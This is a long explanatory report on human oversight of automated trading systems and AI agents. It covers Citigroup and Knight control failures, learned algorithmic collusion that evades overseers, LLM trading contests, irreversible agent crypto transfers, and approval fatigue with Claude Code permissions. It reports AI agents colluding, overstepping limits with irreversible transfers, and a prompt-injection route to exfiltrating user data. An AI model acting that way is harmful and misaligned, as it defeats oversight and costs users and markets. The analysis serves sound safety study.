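An automatic limit can also become less effective over time. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if the share's price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the total sold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold on 6 May.

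A limit that a trader can raise alone gives little protection against that trader's mistakes. In another Citigroup system, which gave clients automatic price quotes, traders changed a maximum-size limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the firm's policy required. They did not know they needed permission, and they raised the limit 31 times.

A year before the $444 billion basket, Citigroup had a smaller failure similar to Knight's. In January 2021 it switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a software bug caused this change to also disable a separate check for duplicate orders. That May, the router began sending repeated orders for a single share at about 600 a second.

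The exchange noticed the orders at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup's technicians stopped them by 2:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 orders, which would have taken about half an hour at the reported rate. The staff monitoring the router had received no alerts because the bug had disabled the check that sent them. Human monitoring is a poor backup for an automatic control if both depend on the same software.

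Knight also stopped its router by hand. In both cases, an unrelated code change had removed a safeguard years or months earlier. Testing each part separately is unlikely to find such a fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time and not following an order through all of them.

### What the rules require

The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

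Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. But the reviewers had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. They had reason to after October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to produce live quotes and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

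The Knight case was the first the SEC brought under the rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to an SEC press release (2013). The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a control could have detected that a few hundred orders were going in and millions were coming out.

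The European Union's MiFID II directive requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of orders before they leave the firm. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, employ enough trained staff and test their systems before using them. Someone designated by senior management must approve any new or substantially changed system before it goes live. Knight's standard was less strict, since one technician could install code on a server without anyone checking it.

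MiFID II also requires a kill function, which lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Britain kept these requirements after leaving the EU. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the kill function is covered by Article 12 of the detailed technical rules, RTS 6, which also require stress tests and an annual self-assessment.

A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so it could not have undone Citigroup's sale of $1.4 billion of shares. Someone also has to decide to use it. At Citigroup, more than ten minutes passed before the trader noticed the strange position, and cancelling the order took about three and a half more. A firm that relies on a kill function needs an alarm that reaches someone with permission to use that function, and an agreed threshold for using it.

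The rules let each firm choose limits that suit its business. This is reasonable, since a sale that would ruin a small broker may be routine for a large bank, but it means a firm can comply nominally with a limit that is too high to matter. The FCA judged that Citigroup's $2 billion limit for each order in a basket was such a limit. Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. The two British regulators fined the firm £27.8 million and £33.9 million.

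The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and most introduced new algorithms slowly, some with small pilot trades. The weaknesses were mainly in people's work. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for each control, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well enough to challenge the traders. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions.

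The FCA required two of the ten firms to make formal commitments, called attestations, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review's findings on hard blocks are encouraging, but ten firms are a small sample, and it did not include large banks like Citigroup. The regulator also started from the firms' self-assessments. Knight's experience shows how such an assessment can confirm that every existing control works and still fail to notice that a control is missing. The FCA did look for omissions, and found that some self-assessments had skipped parts of the rules entirely.

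### The five-second pause of 2010

A firm can cancel its own orders but cannot make other firms buy when everyone is selling. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length.

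At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Traders were already nervous, and buyers were scarce. According to a passage of the regulators' report reprinted in Mother Jones (2010), high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began rapidly passing the same contracts among themselves.

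This raised trading volume without adding lasting buyers, and the fund's program sold more as volume rose. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If they exchanged 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000, even if most of those trades were the same contracts changing hands.

The program was working as the fund had instructed. According to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the same company had made one sale of similar size in the previous year. For that sale, it set the program to take account of price and time, and people did some of the trading. The first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell, whereas in 2010 the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. Different market conditions explain part of the difference, but the earlier settings would have restrained the program when prices fell.

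By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen 5.1%, and the outstanding orders to buy had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes they rose 6.4%.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. No firm's kill function could have done this, because buyers had to return and a kill function only removes orders. The recovery did not depend on the fund stopping, either. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling into a rising market until 2:51.

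The pause was a limit that the exchange had set in advance for everyone at once. Five seconds is too short for most people to understand what has happened, so the pause did not allow careful human review. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it. They recommend making more use of short pauses, each followed by an organised reopening.

A single recovery is limited evidence that pauses work, since prices might have turned anyway and CME has an interest in crediting its own system. The market also remained fragile. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting on each side than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well that day, but that five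 seconds could be too short after major news.

The pause also covered only the E-Mini. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after it, including some that small investors had told their brokers to sell automatically if the price dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. To protect those investors, a pause would have had to cover the linked markets too.

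An exchange is well placed to notice a sudden shortage of buyers or a flood of repeated orders, as one did with Citigroup in 2021, but it usually cannot tell whether an order is what the customer wanted. On the morning of Knight's failure, the exchanges could see millions of orders arriving from Knight, but only Knight had records showing that its customers had placed 212.

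## Trading agents that learn or use language models

Knight's router and Citigroup's selling program followed fixed rules, whereas a program that uses reinforcement learning develops its own strategy. It tries different orders, records the profit from each, and increasingly favours the most profitable ones. A language-model agent starts from a written goal, such as buying energy shares when oil prices rise, and places orders in an account it can access.

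People seldom approve each order a trading agent places, whether the agent learns or uses a language model. Staff at a professional firm can set limits in advance and shut the agent down. A retail customer who connects an agent to her brokerage account may be able to do the same, but she has no risk team to monitor it while she sleeps.

### Two simulated traders

Trading programs that learn could harm a market even if none of them malfunctions. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market to test whether such programs would learn to collude, that is, to keep their joint profits above the competitive level. They note that the SEC has already approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning.

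In each period of the simulation, a new asset trades once and then pays out its true value. Two informed traders know that value beforehand. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the informed and noise traders, but not who placed them.

The informed traders face a conflict that a simplified example can show. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each unit that either trader buys raises the price by $1. Without noise, a trader who buys $x$ units while the other buys $y$ earns:

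$$\text{profit} = x\,(12 - x - y)$$

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | $8.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | $6.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Only B holds back | 4.5 | 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

The two simulated traders both earn more if both limit their buying, but each could then earn still more by buying heavily. Human traders in this position might agree to limit their buying and threaten anyone who broke the agreement. The simulated traders could not communicate and had no information about who else was in the market.

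Each trader used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimated value, $Q$, for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \rho\,Q_{\text{next}})$$

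Here $\pi$ is the profit just made and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest estimate for the next situation. Dou and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.01, so each new result counted for 1% of the estimate. They set $\rho$, the weight on future profits, at 0.95. The programs chose orders at random at first and gradually switched to the orders with the highest estimates.

### Two ways to collude without agreeing

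When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the programs learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. In such a market, the last price shows fairly reliably whether someone traded heavily. Both programs placed modest orders as long as the price had moved only moderately. After a larger move, both traded aggressively, which cut everyone's profits, and then returned to modest orders.

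Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order after the programs had finished learning. When the order was 0.25% of a trader's usual order, the programs did not react on average. When it was 2.5% or more, they traded aggressively in the next period and less aggressively in the one after. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit fell to zero. Within the simulation, this is strong evidence that reacting to past prices sustained the collusion.

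The programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. The share is similar in the simplified example, where a full cartel earns 12.5% more than competing traders, so a 10% gain is four-fifths of the cartel's extra profit.

In noisier markets, or where few investors ignored news, the last price revealed little about what the other trader had done. The programs still earned collusive profits, but because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose cautious orders always earn $5, while bold ones either earn $20 or lose $8 with equal probability, an average of $6. A program that loses on its first few bold orders will rate them below cautious ones and stop placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct its estimate. A program that starts with lucky gains keeps placing bold orders and soon corrects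 its overestimate. When both programs underrate bold orders, they both trade cautiously and profit.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both mechanisms made prices less accurate and made it harder to trade without moving the price. In the simplified example, the price should move by $12, but it moves by $8 under competition and $6 under collusion.

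### What the overseer of one trader would see

A person overseeing one of these programs would see a series of fairly small, profitable orders, with no messages to a competitor and no instruction to cooperate. A burst of heavier trading after a large price move would look like an ordinary reaction to the market. A maximum order size would not help, because collusion makes the orders smaller. She could read the program's table of values, but in the main simulations it had 46,500 entries, none of them labelled as a punishment.

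She would probably have nothing to report to a lawyer either. According to Dou and colleagues, antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, so it largely misses this kind of collusion. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This is a fair point about blame, especially for the second mechanism, where each program has just learned badly, but other investors still trade at less accurate prices.

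A firm could repeat Dou and colleagues' test on its own program by disturbing the price in a simulator and checking whether the program retaliates. That might expose a price-trigger strategy, but not a program that had only learned to trade cautiously. An exchange or regulator has the advantage of seeing orders from many firms, but would still need to know what competitive trading would have looked like. The researchers could calculate that because they had built the market and knew every asset's true value.

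### From the simulation to real markets

The results come from simulations rather than real trading. Most simulations included only two informed traders, and collusion weakened when the researchers added more. Real traders are also unsure what an asset is worth, and many use different methods. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, although Dou and colleagues were revising it for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

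The programs also learned very slowly, needing between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on stable strategies. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years. A newer result weakens this objection. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that a more advanced learning method could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or just over two trading days at the same pace. In 36% of his simulations, the programs also learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. But Frick's programs set prices for two competing sellers with perfectly predictable demand, a much simpler setting than a stock market.

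Firms can also avoid the wait by training programs in simulated markets before using real money, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But the programs in the study learned together, and programs trained by separate firms might not coordinate when they first trade in the same market.

Language-model agents can collude too. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study of simulated auctions in which seller agents colluded more when they could message each other. Some models colluded more readily than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behaviour. Language-model agents may leave clearer evidence of collusion than Q-learning programs, which write no messages for an overseer to read.

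### Alpha Arena

The best-known public trial of language models as traders is Alpha Arena, which the research firm Nof1 ran with six models from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says that each model received $10,000 to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, using numerical data and with "zero human intervention". Nobody approved the trades, so the main limit on each model's losses was its $10,000 stake. The table shows the final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

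| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Other accounts report slightly different figures, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%.

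The ranking is weak evidence of skill, because the contest could have had a different winner if it had ended on another day. At one point DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead, according to ForkLog, but it finished with a gain of $489.

A rough calculation shows how much luck could explain. Suppose six traders have no skill and an average return of zero, and that luck gives each one's return over 17 days a standard deviation of 30%. This is close to the actual spread among the six models. If their results are independent and follow a bell curve, there is about a 79% chance that at least one gains 22% or more. Now suppose one trader really does have an edge worth 3% every 17 days. For its average gain to be twice as large as the uncertainty from luck, the number of 17-day runs would have to be:

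$$n=\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2\times 30\%}{3\%}\right)^2=400$$

That is almost 19 years of trading. A trader who took smaller risks would need less time. The four large losses are harder to explain by luck, but the models were trading on the same exchange at the same time, so one market move could have caused several of the losses.

Nof1 warned that short-term returns might be due to chance, according to *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*. For its second season, it planned longer tests and several prompts per model. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models would also be able to search the web and take multiple steps. Nof1's founder told ThinkAdvisor that giving a language model money and "just having it go" was "not a thing yet".

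These models are about a year old, and newer ones may trade better, but the evidence from 2026 is still unimpressive. Research cited by the Wall Street Journal found that models asked to build investment strategies tended to pick a few expensive, much-discussed companies and did not beat passive benchmarks, according to Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, by a practitioner writing as magis, found no public project that had shown a lasting advantage on new data.

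Public results may be biased in both directions. A professional firm with a profitable agent has good reason to keep quiet about it, while individuals tend to talk about their gains. In Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, a 19-year-old investor and content creator said an agent had helped him turn $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months. His story is no better evidence than Qwen's win without the results of everyone who tried something similar.

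### Transfers that nobody could reverse

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had been running for three days, gave all its holdings of a cryptocurrency token to a stranger on X. Its developer, Nik Pash, who worked for OpenAI, had given it about $50,000 to trade with and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money*, a report produced by Finder.

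The stranger had jokingly asked for money to treat an uncle's tetanus. SMARTmania's *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony* reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent more than 52 million, about a thousand times as many. Estimates of their value range from about $250,000, the agent's figure, to $441,000. The stranger quickly sold most of them but got much less than they were worth on paper because there were few buyers.

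The transfer needed no one's approval and could not be reversed, since blockchain transfers are final. CoinTurk's *Lobstar Wilde kripto cüzdanında yapay zekâ hatası* attributes the error to a misread amount, possibly a misplaced decimal point. Pash could not have stepped in between the decision and the loss, but he could have capped transfer sizes beforehand. A model can fail to follow an instruction like "Make no mistakes", but a cap in the wallet's software would have held even if the model misread the amount.

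In May 2026 an attacker got into 14 users' wallets at Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency trades from plain-language requests. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users said they lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker exploited the trust between Bankr's agent and Grok, xAI's chatbot, to get unauthorised transactions approved. One victim suspected that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way.

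If Xian is right, the transactions did go through an approval step, but no person took part in it. Bankr halted all swaps and transfers once it identified the attack, and it promised to repay the victims. It cannot take the tokens back from the attacker, so repayment depends on the company having enough money and keeping its word.

### Customers who hand an account to an agent

Lobstar Wilde was one developer's experiment, but in 2026 several American brokers began offering trading agents to ordinary customers. Robinhood launched its service on 27 May. According to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, about one for every 400 Robinhood customers. Moomoo, a smaller trading platform, launched its service in April. Its US chief executive, who has an interest in giving a high figure, estimates that agents could account for 20% of its trading volume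 by the end of the year.

The services give customers very different roles. The table draws on Finder's review of the companies' disclosures.

| Service | What the customer does | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Receives a notice of each trade and can disconnect the agent | Money deposited in a separate account |
| Public Agents | Approves each agent before it starts | The instructions she approved |
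| SoFi (Composer) | Writes trading rules and can test them on past data | The rules |
| Coinbase for Agents | Sets the agent's permissions | Amount of capital, permitted assets and trade size |
| Coinbase Advisor | Approves every action | No action without her approval |
| Webull MCP Server | Checks orders and monitors positions | No separate account described |

Only a Coinbase Advisor customer is in the loop for every action. A Robinhood customer is on the loop. She gets a notice after a trade, when she can prevent only the next one. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) confirms that the agent can spend only what she deposits in its account. If she deposits $2,000 and goes to bed, that limit protects the rest of her savings better than the notices do.

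All five companies put the risk of bad trades on the customer. When an American broker fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets, but not investment losses. Unlike Pash, a customer whose agent buys the wrong shares can sell them, but only at the market price.

A limit on one account also does not address the combined effect of many agents, which may all sell at once if they rely on similar models and data. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* explains that a market can produce sensible prices even when its traders are naive, provided their errors are independent. If thousands of customers use the same few models, their agents' errors may not be independent, even if each customer supervises her own agent well.

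The Swedish bank Avanza offers a service that uses an algorithm to pick shares for customers who invest at least one million kronor. Because a licensed firm runs the service, that firm must assess whether it suits each customer and handle complaints. Realtid points out that savers who build their own agents get neither protection, and that Sweden's financial regulator is not responsible for supervising private individuals' agents.

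### What regulators expect

Regulators have mostly told professional firms that existing duties still apply. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, published observations on AI agents in January 2026. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists several risks, including that an agent may act beyond its intended scope and authority. The *GenAI* section of FINRA's annual oversight report suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them, but it leaves those decisions to the firms.

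FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in October 2026 that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He also wants firms to have people accountable for processes that move to AI. In a March speech summarised in Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins similarly called the agency's mandate technology-neutral and cautioned against detailed rules for every new technology. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, reports that the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers in October not to wait for guidance, which might come "too late".

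The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, issued its final guidance in October. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), it asks firms to define specific conditions under which an agent must obtain human approval, and to supervise more closely where the use is riskier or the agent more autonomous. A bank might, for example, let an agent rebalance a small portfolio but require a signature before it trades a new type of product.

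The Board also dropped its June draft's recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". The final version warns that agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. The change makes sense because managers rely on employees to know many things that nobody wrote down. For example, a human assistant asked to send a stranger a small tip would probably have hesitated before sending everything.

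Brokers and regulators disagree most about agents that customers bring themselves. Robinhood states in its terms that it does not control, supervise or audit them. A reasonable argument for this position is that the customer chooses the agent, another company makes it, and brokers do not normally ask customers to justify their own trades. But the broker handles every order and is well placed to cap its size. Robinhood's support staff can also compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did.

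In June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC to settle the matter (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They put 13 questions to Atkins, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, what liability the agent's developer bears, and whether the SEC had required order limits or approval procedures. They wanted answers by 31 July. Nobody had reported a public reply when Finder published its review in August.

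In November, Britain's FCA issued guidance, described in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, that makes a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for the AI systems they use, including those from outside suppliers. Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. A developer whose agent gives financial advice or provides payment services may need FCA authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

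## Coding agents: what happens to permission requests

A coding agent writes and runs software on a developer's computer, so it can do almost anything there that she can, including delete her files. Anthropic's Claude Code, one of the most widely used, originally kept her in the loop by requiring her approval for every file change and command. Many users have since moved onto the loop, letting the agent run and interrupting it when something looks wrong. They can also set limits in advance on what it may access or change.

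### One session, from plan to command

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. The agent searches the project's files and writes a plan, which she can approve or reject. It then edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. It does much of this through the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that shell commands made up more than 45% of agents' actions.

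Each of those commands produced a request under the original settings, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". A user who tires of these requests can click "don't ask again", write a standing rule for a type of command, or bypass the checks altogether. Some rules allow more than they seem to. If she lets the agent run any Python program without asking, it can write and run one that deletes files.

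According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had by June 2026 either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second program called a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to manual approval.

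| Setting | What a command needs before it runs | If the user is away | User's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Her approval | The agent waits | In the loop |
| Standing rules | Her approval, unless a rule covers it | Covered commands run | In the loop for the rest |
| Auto mode | The classifier's approval | Allowed commands run | On the loop |
| Checks bypassed | Nothing | Every command runs | On the loop |

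### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents that took place before auto mode existed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and next stopping.

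Anthropic's explanation is that new users who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session.

The agent also works for longer without stopping. In the longest 0.1% of turns, the time before it stopped rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the increase applies to rare, ambitious uses. Anthropic notes that the time rose smoothly even as it released new models, which suggests that users were granting more freedom as well as getting better software. The mix of users also affects turn length. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, points out that the longest turns became shorter in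 early 2026, when the number of users suddenly doubled.

Among Anthropic staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interruptions and interventions are measured differently, so interruptions can become more common with experience even as people intervene less often overall.

Anthropic sells the product it is measuring, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on its private data. Its logs show that a user clicked "approve" but not whether the user read the command. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford offer a partial check. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the longest 0.1% of turns lasted almost an hour, both close to Anthropic's results.

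The two studies differ on how often agents ask for help. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked. Both could be right, since Anthropic's comparison covers only the most complex tasks. Like Waymo's requests to remote staff, an agent's questions help only if the software detects its own uncertainty.

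Whether interrupting an agent is less oversight than approving each command, or a different kind, depends on the error. If the agent spends forty minutes building the wrong feature, a user who checks in after ten can redirect it and lose little. She may judge the direction of the work better than she would judge a hundred separate commands. But a command that deletes a folder can finish in under a second, before she can interrupt it. Unless she was already approving such commands without reading them, she has given up the chance to block them and got almost nothing in return.

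### What approvals catch

In Anthropic's later figures, users approved 97% of requests to run an action, which suggests that many had stopped paying attention to what they approved. People in the field call this approval fatigue, and it sets in after enough harmless requests. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they had not stopped exercising judgement altogether.

Like the Polish clerks' low override rate, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic therefore tested for inattention with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to work out how the testers' refusals and the classifier's blocks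 overlapped.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

Requiring the tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. Human approval might add more if people saw only a handful of requests, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop may have another cause, because testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner.

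The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose customer data is at stake. Each saw a single dangerous command, so the test also doesn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier would block. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

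Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests do not make people behave safely. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

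Willison's main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had few successful attacks to prevent. Willison describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could catch. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them secretly sends out the user's data. The command would look routine to a person as well. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

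An organisation that still relies on approvals can test them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the company's policy states. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and planting deliberate errors among the proposals. Such a test could have shown Citigroup that its traders were overriding warnings without reading them.

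### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. This is more troubling than approval fatigue, which might pass with a night's sleep. Their argument extends Bainbridge's point about automation to software agents. Agents produce more steps and text than users can follow, so users start approving without analysis. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill to spot mistakes. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

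The evidence they cite is much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot follow everything | A study of developers who supervise agents | Research on situation awareness since the 1990s |
| Users approve without analysis | The same study, users' own accounts and companies' statements | Experiments on automation bias and on bored operators of unmanned vehicles |
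| Users lose skill | No direct measurement | Colonoscopy, essay writing with chatbots, surveys of AI users |
| Training rewards easy approval | None; a proposed mechanism | Research on chatbots that flatter users |

The study of developers, which Passi co-wrote, found that experienced developers took shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people supervise agents imperfectly, but not that their supervision has got worse. Anthropic's falling refusal rate also concerns agents and supports the second step, but it measures attention within one session, not skill lost over months.

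*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who considered monitoring more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. The strain might cause the careless approvals, or people who understand less of the code might find monitoring harder. To test the third step, researchers would have to measure how well developers find planted faults without an agent, then repeat the test after months of heavy agent use.

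The last step does not require retraining a language model. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that records a developer's approvals, rejections and edits, and uses them to decide how often to consult her. If she approves everything because she is tired, such an agent could treat her approvals as a preference for fewer questions. Nobody has yet tested the prototype in a controlled study, so whether this happens is unknown.

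One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions she has to authorise as its plan unfolds. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, since experienced users who stop reading each command and watch the direction of the work have adapted to some extent. A second objection is that better-trained agents will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers train agents partly on what users prefer, and users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical.

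### Letting an agent earn more freedom

Supporters of graduated autonomy agree that nobody can approve every action in a long task, but they are more optimistic about what to do next. They would require human decisions only at a few defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and use software and periodic reviews for the rest. Operators would relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

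Singapore's government framework for AI agents suggests human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and actions that cross boundaries set by the user. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

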